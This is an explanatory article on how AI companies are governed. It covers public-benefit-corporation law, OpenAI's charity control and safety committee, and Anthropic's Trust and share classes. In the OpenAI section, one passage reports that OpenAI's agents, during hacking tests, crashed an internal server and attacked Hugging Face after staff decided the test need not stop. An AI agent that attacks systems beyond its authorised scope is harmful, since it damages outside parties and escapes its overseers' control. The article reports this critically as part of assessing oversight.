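It has become easier for a company to stop being a PBC. When the Delaware General Assembly created PBCs, it required holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve an exit. It also let shareholders who had opposed becoming a PBC ask a court to set a fair cash price for their shares. Legislators removed these rules in 2020, and section 363 now only forbids mergers between PBCs and non-profits. A PBC can become an ordinary corporation if its board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, as with most other charter changes. A company that wants to make leaving harder has to write a higher threshold, or someone else's veto, into its charter.

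### Why the law allows restraint but rarely compels it

Section 365(b) treats directors who have to strike the balance as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision was informed and disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose two developers' boards read the same test results, which suggest a small chance that a new model will help criminals. One board waits three months and the other releases the model the next day. The law protects both boards if they were informed and disinterested.

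Under section 365(c), a director who owns shares can also count as "disinterested", because ownership doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest when the director balances profit against the public benefit. Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That is an average of $21 billion each. A founder on the board could vote to release a model and still count as disinterested, even with that much money depending on the share price.

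A shareholder who thought a board had neglected safety would probably do better to argue that the board was uninformed. Directors who approved a release without asking for the test results would be hard to defend. The law firm Wachtell Lipton warns that PBC status is "not a free pass" and that directors need a clear record showing that they considered the relevant interests (*Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The need for a record gives safety staff a little leverage, because a careful company lawyer will want their findings in the board's papers, but it doesn't oblige the board to act on them.

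Even a shareholder who won would be unlikely to get money from the directors. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for mistakes made in good faith. Section 365(c) treats a failure to balance competing interests as such a mistake unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A court could still block a decision or order the board to reconsider it with better information, though the board might then reach the same decision.

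The legal permission still helps directors who want to delay a model's release. They can openly say they are protecting the public, without having to argue that the delay will eventually recover its cost. Anthropic warned investors that its board might not resolve conflicts in shareholders' favour, according to CNA. Whether directors use this freedom depends largely on who appoints them, which the PBC statute lets the company decide.

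### The first ruling on PBC directors

For 13 years no Delaware court ruled directly on these duties, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The first decision came on 29 July 2026 in *Drakes Landing*, a case brought by shareholders who wanted a better price.

The company was MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) describes the case. In January 2025 MPower was about to break a condition of its loans because it was short of cash. Two of its lenders, which already owned 25.5% of its shares, offered to lend more if they could convert their debt into shares. Conversion would raise their stake to nearly 85%, leaving the other shareholders with about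 15%. Three directors with no personal interest in the deal hired their own advisers, looked for better offers and then approved the lenders' offer. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the three hadn't searched hard enough.

When directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. Lawyers call this the *Revlon* duty, after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no such duty, because a rule that only price matters would contradict the statute's requirement that they balance competing interests. He left open whether courts should still look more closely than usual at how a PBC's directors balance those interests in a sale.

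Cook dismissed the case under section 365(b). The shareholders had accepted that the three directors were disinterested. They had given facts about the search for a better price, but nothing solid about whether the directors had informed themselves about the public benefit or the other people affected. Cook also read the last part of the test as requiring "waste", a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing. The shareholders couldn't show that, because MPower had received about $28 million in loans.

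The same reasoning could defeat a suit over safety. MPower's shareholders lost because they talked only about price. A shareholder who complained only that a developer's board had overlooked the public might likewise lose for not addressing the other interests. The waste test would be no easier to meet, since even a reckless release brings in revenue.

MPower's shareholders also sued the lenders for helping the directors breach their duties. That claim failed automatically, because the directors hadn't breached any. A cloud supplier or investor that pressed a developer's board to release a model early could use the same defence.

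*Drakes Landing* is one decision by a trial court, and Delaware's Supreme Court might rule differently. The uncertainty has deterred some companies. Etsy, the online marketplace, cited it in 2017 as one reason for not becoming a PBC, according to CNA.

### How listing made it cheaper to sue Anthropic

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, a shareholder with a single share can bring a derivative suit, which is a claim against the directors on the company's behalf. Section 367 sets a minimum stake for public benefit corporations, as Open Casebook notes. People who sue to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% or shares worth $2 million.

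At Anthropic's private valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion. The seven founders' current holdings average about 1.4%, so even a founder probably could not have sued alone. Google and Amazon may have owned enough to sue, but they are suppliers that gain when more people use Claude, so they were unlikely to seek slower releases in court.

On 19 November Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17, making its existing shares worth about $1.3 trillion. Two per cent of them would have cost $26 billion, but the law requires only the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares, so about 20,600 shares were enough. The listing cut the stake needed to sue by a factor of nearly 10,000. Among listed companies, the 2% rule matters only for those worth less than $100 million, where 2% is less than $2 million.

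Shareholders can combine their shares to reach the threshold. The Paypers expects the listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, so two or three of them could qualify together if they owned their shares outright. They might also know whether the board had seen a particular test result, which an outside investor would struggle to find out.

In a derivative suit, the plaintiff must normally have been a shareholder when the directors made the disputed decision, so buying shares afterwards isn't enough. The plaintiff must also either ask the board to act first or show why asking would be pointless. In Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), the threshold applied only to derivative suits. Legislators have since extended it to any action to enforce the balance, so shareholders can no longer avoid it by bringing another kind of suit.

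An investor who thinks Anthropic is too cautious can use the same right to sue, because shareholders' financial interests are among those the board must balance. A hedge fund could buy $2 million of shares in a few minutes and sue over the next delay. It would probably lose, since section 365(b) protects a cautious board as well as a hasty one. But profit-seeking investors own far more of the market than people who would pay to enforce a safety mission, so the cheaper right may lead to more complaints about delay than about haste.

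Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to someone merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by what the company does. Anthropic's stated benefit is for humanity, but a member of the public who doesn't own shares can't sue its directors for neglecting it.

### What an ordinary corporation could do anyway

Directors of an ordinary corporation already have a lot of freedom. They may help outsiders only to increase the company's long-term value (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*), but judges rarely second-guess an informed board about what will be profitable in ten years. A board that wanted to test a model for another month could cite the cost of lawsuits or the customers it might lose after an accident.

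The difference is clearest when someone wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Elon Musk's offer merely because they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. His offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a PBC could have considered the effect on the public.

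Public-benefit status could matter in the sale of a small testing company such as Apollo Research. Suppose a frontier developer offered $300 million for it, and a buyer with no models of its own offered $200 million. If the tester were an ordinary corporation and its directors had decided to sell, they would normally have to take the $300 million. The directors of a public benefit corporation could accept the lower offer to keep the tester independent of the companies it examines.

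Even in a sale, public-benefit status may change the outcome less often than the rule suggests. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against MPower's directors under section 144 as well. That section, which Delaware amended in 2025, also covers ordinary corporations and protects many deals that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. Directors of an ordinary company with a similar committee might therefore have won the same case. Anthropic is also unlikely to need the freedom to refuse a buyer, because few could afford a company worth $1.3 trillion.

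### xAI's exit and the other listed PBCs

Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its public-benefit status without announcing it. Nevada's business register, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), dates the company to 9 March 2023. Musk set it up as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, to benefit society and the environment. Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, which is more than Delaware requires, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

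xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) on 9 May 2024, after 14 months at most. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that state records show the change. It attracted so little notice that xAI's lawyers still called the company a PBC in a court case a year later. xAI didn't take the status back when it merged with Musk's social network X.

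This shows how little public-benefit status restrains a private company whose controlling owner no longer wants it. A listed company would find it harder to drop the status quietly, because it has to tell its shareholders what they are voting on. At Anthropic, directors elected by the Trust would also have a say before any vote.

Other listed PBCs offer little evidence about how a frontier developer will behave. Anthropic is by far the most valuable listed PBC. Reuters expected this before Anthropic listed, in a report carried by The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* The others include the insurer Lemonade, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software developer Veeva Systems. Veeva listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, so investors in a successful public company will sometimes accept PBC status.

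Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Warby Parker seldom faces that test because its stated benefit is to give people access to products that improve their sight, which it does by selling glasses. Anthropic can make a similar argument about most of what it sells, but not about a model its own testers think is too dangerous to release.

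## OpenAI: a charity in control of a company

Since October 2025, the company's charter has required OpenAI's directors to disregard lost revenue when deciding what to do about a model that its testers think is too dangerous to release. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors. Over the previous ten years, OpenAI's need for capital had repeatedly weakened the charity, until two state attorneys general stopped the company from ending the charity's control altogether.

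### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI's founding certificate of December 2015, filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), irrevocably dedicates the charity's property to charitable purposes. The directors were the charity's only members, so they elected and removed one another. Donors gave $137 million in cash, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). By 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, more than 70 times as much.

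The for-profit company they set up that year accepted investment but capped investors' returns. In TechCrunch's example, a first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the charity would get the other $2 billion. OpenAI also let only a minority of directors hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

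The cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. First-round investors put in just over $100 million, so they could collect more than $10 billion before the charity received anything from their share. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. After five rises, the investor in the example could keep about $2.5 billion of the $3 billion, leaving the charity about $500 million instead of $2 billion.

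### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed Altman, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about the meeting beforehand, according to Fortune (2023). The four directors also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

The directors had clear legal power to do this. The charity's original bylaws let a majority of them remove a director at any time, with or without cause, and act in writing without a meeting or notice. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* also traced the board's powers to these bylaws. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), Delaware holds directors of non-profits to much the same duties as directors of businesses. OpenAI's directors, however, owed their loyalty to the mission rather than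 to investors.

Microsoft had no vote on the board, but both it and the staff could put pressure on the directors. Talks over the weekend failed, the board appointed a second interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered Altman a job. By Monday, 505 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and Altman returned, Sherwood News reported. Microsoft was willing to hire them too. If they had moved there, the charity would have controlled a company that had lost most of its staff, and those employees would have continued the work outside the charity's control.

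Employees also held equity in the for-profit company, and many expected to sell some of it soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That equity would have been worth very little if the company had collapsed. But many employees also admired Altman, and the directors had given them almost no explanation, so nobody can say how much the money influenced them.

Altman returned five days after his dismissal. According to *Non-profit motives*, Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the six directors who kept a seat on the new board. The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't make the staff work for his replacement. Later directors may be slower to use this power because they know that most of those who dismissed Altman lost their seats for it.

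### The plan to end the charity's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation should run the business by itself. The charity would own shares in it and pay for projects in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors wanted ordinary shares before supplying the money it now needed, and that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". But its founders had designed the 2019 structure partly to keep those interests from coming first. Investors had also provided $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that it would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional company, according to The Fletcher School.

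The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, and either could have challenged the plan in court. Delaware had begun a review in October 2024. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, a group that includes former OpenAI employees and public-interest lawyers, published *An Open Letter* urging both officials to step in. On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the charity would keep control after all, crediting discussions with the two attorneys general and with civic leaders.

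OpenAI still removed the profit caps. Altman wrote that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. This reason is weak, because if competition keeps profits modest, no investor reaches a cap and the caps cost investors nothing. Investors gain from the removal only if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, and in that case the charity would have received the profits above the caps.

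Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure with the abandoned plan and the final result.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
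| Profits above the caps | Go to the charity | Go to shareholders | Go to shareholders |
| Charity's stake | Reportedly about 2% | Reportedly worth $30 billion | 26%, worth $130 billion, and a warrant |
| Charity's rights over AGI | The charity governs it | None mentioned | No special rights |

### Who owns OpenAI now

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. Afterwards the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation appoints the directors through a special class of OpenAI shares, Class N, and would keep that right if its 26% shrank. Fortune (2026) confused ownership with control when it wrote that the charity had ceded 74% control.

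Microsoft also gained access until 2032 to OpenAI's models, including any that an independent panel confirms to be AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its rights to OpenAI's technology had previously excluded AGI, so the charity could have decided not to sell AGI.

The Foundation's warrant entitles it to extra shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, that would mean a valuation above $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the charity a reason to prefer speed when the public needs caution. The warrant seems unlikely to discourage a delay of a few months, because the number of extra shares depends on the price at the end of the 15 years. The Foundation's ordinary stake creates a more immediate conflict. It was worth almost $200 billion by September 2026, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation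 about $2 billion.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI signed a memorandum of commitments to California on 27 October 2025, and the state agreed not to object to the recapitalisation (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarises the similar commitments that Delaware obtained.

#### Safety decisions without regard to profit

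The company's directors must consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. They cannot take shareholders' losses into account, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh those losses against harm to the public.

OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of which decisions count as safety decisions, so its managers might treat lobbying against a safety law, or how much computing power safety research gets, as ordinary business. The mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity also leaves room for profit, because a director could sincerely argue that an early release helps more people, or that its revenue will pay for later safety work.

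#### Power over the directors

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or give other shares a vote on directors. These rights last as long as the Foundation holds its OpenAI Class N shares, though its board may decide to give them up.

The Foundation's board has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. When the charity reviews the company's decisions, these nine are mostly reviewing their own decisions. The memorandum requires them to take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's own compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers. A director who has just approved a launch as good for the company would find it awkward to then vote against it for the charity.

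Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At the stakes held in October 2025, reaching two-thirds without the Foundation would have required about 90% of the other shares. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so this is a small threat to its control unless its stake falls a lot.

OpenAI has made it harder to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company's new bylaws require two-thirds of its non-employee directors to agree, whereas a simple majority of the charity's board used to be enough, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The company has eight such directors, so three of them can now block his dismissal. The new rule wouldn't have prevented his dismissal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted for it.

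#### The power to halt a release

When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the charity and can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

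The committee could fail without anyone openly breaking the agreement. Its members are part-time and depend on the company to tell them when something is wrong. Neither the contract that gives the committee its right of approval nor the 2024 resolution that defines its powers is public. The Foundation can also change those powers. It must warn California's attorney general of any important change, but the memorandum doesn't require the attorney general's consent.

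#### Notice to the states

The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own rights over directors or a move of either organisation's headquarters out of the state. The notice doesn't count until it includes all the important facts. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

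Even with notice, the state would have to go to court to stop a change it disliked. Delaware took more than a year to review the recapitalisation. If OpenAI proposed something equally complicated, officials with only three weeks' notice would have to sue before they fully understood it, or persuade the company to wait.

### The verdict against Musk

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning the charity's work into a business. He asked for both men to be removed and for up to $134 billion, which he said should go to the charity. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever, and that Musk had wanted to control the company himself.

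On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). Under the filing deadlines, Musk could sue only over harm suffered after a cut-off date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports. The jury found that any harm had occurred earlier.

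The jury answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) points out. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders misused a charity in 2019, and the 2025 recapitalisation raises separate questions. Musk said he would appeal, but lawyers quoted in Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) thought he was unlikely to succeed because appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

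### How the committee has used its power

Most of what the public knows about the Safety and Security Committee's work came from the trial. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that the company had never resisted.

Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence that the charity's control has some effect. Delaying a model is much easier than dismissing a chief executive, because it doesn't give hundreds of employees a reason to leave. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The company may have accepted the delays readily because they did it little harm.

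In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's record on 20 commitments to the states. It judged that OpenAI had kept five, partly kept one and possibly broken three. It presumed that OpenAI had kept another eight, mostly because it saw no sign of a breach. The last three were unclear or not yet due. The group has campaigned against the restructuring from the start, so it deserves credit for giving OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on eight points. The eight presumptions also mean that outsiders can't check many of the promises.

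The group's most serious doubt concerns the Hugging Face hack. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. OpenAI realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after that company disclosed the attack.

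Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. The memorandum covers model development as well as release, so the committee could have acted if it had known. But staff made these decisions during testing, and a committee that mainly reviews finished models would have learned of them too late.

Not For Private Gain also found no evidence that the charity employs anyone to help the committee supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the charity a grantmaking organisation. His description is worrying because he leads the charity, whose committee has the final say on safety under the agreements.

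OpenAI does not appear to have answered the assessment publicly, but it soon dealt with one of the complaints. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and to the committee. His appointment fulfilled a promise to add, within a year, a second Foundation director who doesn't sit on the company's board. Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

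The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) called this the bare minimum, since the other nine directors still serve on both boards. It also listed directors' business interests, such as D'Angelo's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Christiano may still make a difference, because two members with no duty to the company have more influence on a small committee than on a board of 11.

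OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real disadvantage to competitors, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee asked for the pause. If managers made the decision themselves, it is evidence that they are cautious, but not that the charity controls the company.

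### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Charities in Denmark have controlled large businesses, such as the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk, for generations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk but owns about 28% of the shares, close to the OpenAI Foundation's original 26% stake in OpenAI.

Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies survived longer, replaced their managers less often and relied less on debt. A company under non-profit control can evidently be stable, though the events of November 2023 might suggest otherwise. But the companies that founders give to foundations are often already profitable, so some might have lasted just as long under other owners.

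The Danish evidence is much less informative about whether a charity will give up sales to protect the public. Many of these foundations exist partly to keep their company strong, so they seldom have to choose between its success and their own purpose. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out seven of Novo Nordisk's directors, including the chair, because it thought the board had reacted too slowly as rivals took the company's market for weight-loss drugs. It was pushing the company to compete harder, whereas the OpenAI Foundation may have to use its power to restrain OpenAI.

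Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies and found better financial results where the foundation kept more distance from the company, for instance by having different people on each board. They measured profits rather than safety, and companies that were already doing well may have found it easier to keep the boards separate. Still, distance probably helps any foundation that has to judge a company's managers, and OpenAI has chosen to have nine people serve on both boards.

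## Anthropic: a trust that elects the board

Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors don't sit on the board of the company they oversee, so they never have to review their own decisions. They also have no financial stake in Anthropic. But they are less directly involved in its decisions about models, and can usually stop a release only by persuading or replacing directors.

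### The 2023 design

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company said then that public-benefit status doesn't make directors answer to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder" that would choose directors with the public in mind. It expected the Trust to stay out of daily business and prepare for extreme events. For example, the Trust could make sure that managers had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than prioritise being first to market above everything else.

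Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement for Anthropic, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, the trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. The Trust's goal is to strike the same balance of interests that Anthropic's directors must strike.

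Because the trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to hold the trustees to that goal. The trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. The lawyers do not mention a similar right for the public.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have elected their own successors since then. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees but don't need their agreement. They can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, though the company may refuse if answering would reveal customers' secrets or if the work involved would clearly outweigh the benefit.

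The Trust gets its power from Class T, a special class of Anthropic shares that carries the right to elect directors. At first, the Trust could fill one of five board seats. It was to gain the right to fill a majority as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money, within four years at the latest.

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and included a way to undo it. The trustees could change it with the agreement of the stockholders or, in the early years, the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the Trust or take away its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and his colleagues called this a failsafe that protects stockholders. The required majority would rise as the Trust's power grew.

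### Five classes of shares

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it kept the Trust and gave the company's seven founders a new power. The S-1 sets out five classes of shares, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds details about who holds them.

| Anthropic shares | Who holds them | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
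| Class A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| Class T (one share) | The Trust | No | Elects the Class T directors, a majority of the board |
| Class F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors |
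| Class E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders' 50.1% does not count when the Trust elects directors, and the Trust has no say in general stockholder votes. Selling more shares to the public would not weaken the power of either.

A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The share carries 50.1% of the votes in any general vote, so four founders who agree can win even if every other stockholder opposes them. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, and public stockholders decide the outcome.

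Class F ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three founders remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes, which would give them control. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can keep a say in this vote after giving away 98% of their shares.

In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for its newer investors to elect, so that they would always be represented. Outside investors lost that seat when the company listed. Stockholders in general now elect that director, which means the founders can choose that person too.

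### Does the Trust elect three directors or four?

Reports disagree about how many of the seven directors the Trust elects. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the forum user loops (2026) counted four in early October. After Anthropic published its S-1, the Associated Press counted three in a report carried by Boston 25 News. The report said the Trust also nominates a director for a seventh seat, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

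The two counts are compatible because the Trust elects four directors but can choose only three of them freely. Anthropic says in the S-1 that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. A majority of seven is four. Mowshowitz, who read the whole document, noted that one of these seats is "trickier" than the rest, which fits the Associated Press account.

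The Associated Press expects the founders to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", where a single holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the seats the Trust elects. It is using the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. As a member, she can help veto the Trust's fourth director.

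This condition may be new. A post by loops about the company's pre-listing certificate of incorporation listed four seats for the Trust and mentioned no committee. If the condition first appeared at the listing, the Trust lost the power to freely choose a board majority just as Anthropic took on public investors.

The Trust has rarely had four directors on the board. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority, after the Trust chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The majority ended less than six weeks later, when Jay Kreps, another Trust-appointed director, resigned on 22 May. His seat was still empty in early October. The Trust's other directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell, but loops inferred that it was the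 Trust because the other seats were accounted for.

### Who can overrule the Trust?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the public couldn't tell whether the Trust had any real power. Anthropic had said that a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large that supermajority had to be. If a few big investors could reach the threshold together, the Trust would keep its powers only as long as they allowed it to.

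He later quoted some of the numbers from the certificate in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could change the Trust's rights in two ways. The first required 85% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares and non-voting preferred shares. The second required separate approval from the founders, holders of half of the earliest preferred shares, and holders of three-quarters of the other voting preferred shares.

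These thresholds partly address the criticism. Anyone with just over 15% of the votes could block the first route, and the founders could block the second. Amazon's shares had no votes, so the company could not have helped to reach 85%. But the trust agreement might have contained an easier way to end the Trust than those in the certificate.

By October 2026 Anthropic had amended the certificate, and loops found nothing in the new version that let stockholders override the Trust. Turning the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public then.

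Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, which carry votes on certain protections, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Mowshowitz says employees get these shares almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. Accounts of an override by investors most likely describe the arrangement before the listing. The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors can no longer form a supermajority without them.

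The Trust can put three people of its choice on the board, so "powerless" is too strong a word for it. No outside investor can stop it from doing so, which should ease Stein-Perlman's original worry about large investors. But the Trust now depends on the goodwill of the company's leaders and employees. Employees who have pledged shares to charity may care more than most about the mission, but they also have a reason to want those shares to be worth a lot.

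The balance would change if the founders left. Class E shares end when Class F shares do, so the founders and employees would lose this way of overruling the Trust, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. A hostile investor would then have to win at least two annual elections to replace most of a board of seven, even if stockholders elected every director.

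### Replacing the chief executive

The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in December 2023 that the Trust could not remove him or any other employee. The company's prospectus does not give it that power either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The board makes that decision, and four of its seven votes would be enough to dismiss him.

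If the trustees wanted a new chief executive and the directors they elected disagreed, the Trust could replace three of those directors with people who would vote for a change. It would still need a fourth vote, probably from the seventh director, because Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the remaining seats and the founders' vote decides who holds a third. The founders could block the plan by using the nominating committee to keep a sympathetic person in the seventh seat. If that seat were empty, a vote of three to three would fail. But a conflict of interest might keep Dario Amodei from voting on his own job, and then three votes to two could remove him.

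After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could.

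Israel's answer is more accurate today than it was then. Under the 2023 plan, the Trust would eventually have freely chosen three of the five directors, who could together have dismissed a chief executive. To dismiss one now, it needs the vote of a director the founders will accept. This may reassure investors, but trustees who lost confidence in Amodei might be unable to remove him. Even if the trustees got the fourth vote, the founders could try to overrule the Trust with employees' help, and employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

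### Delaying a model

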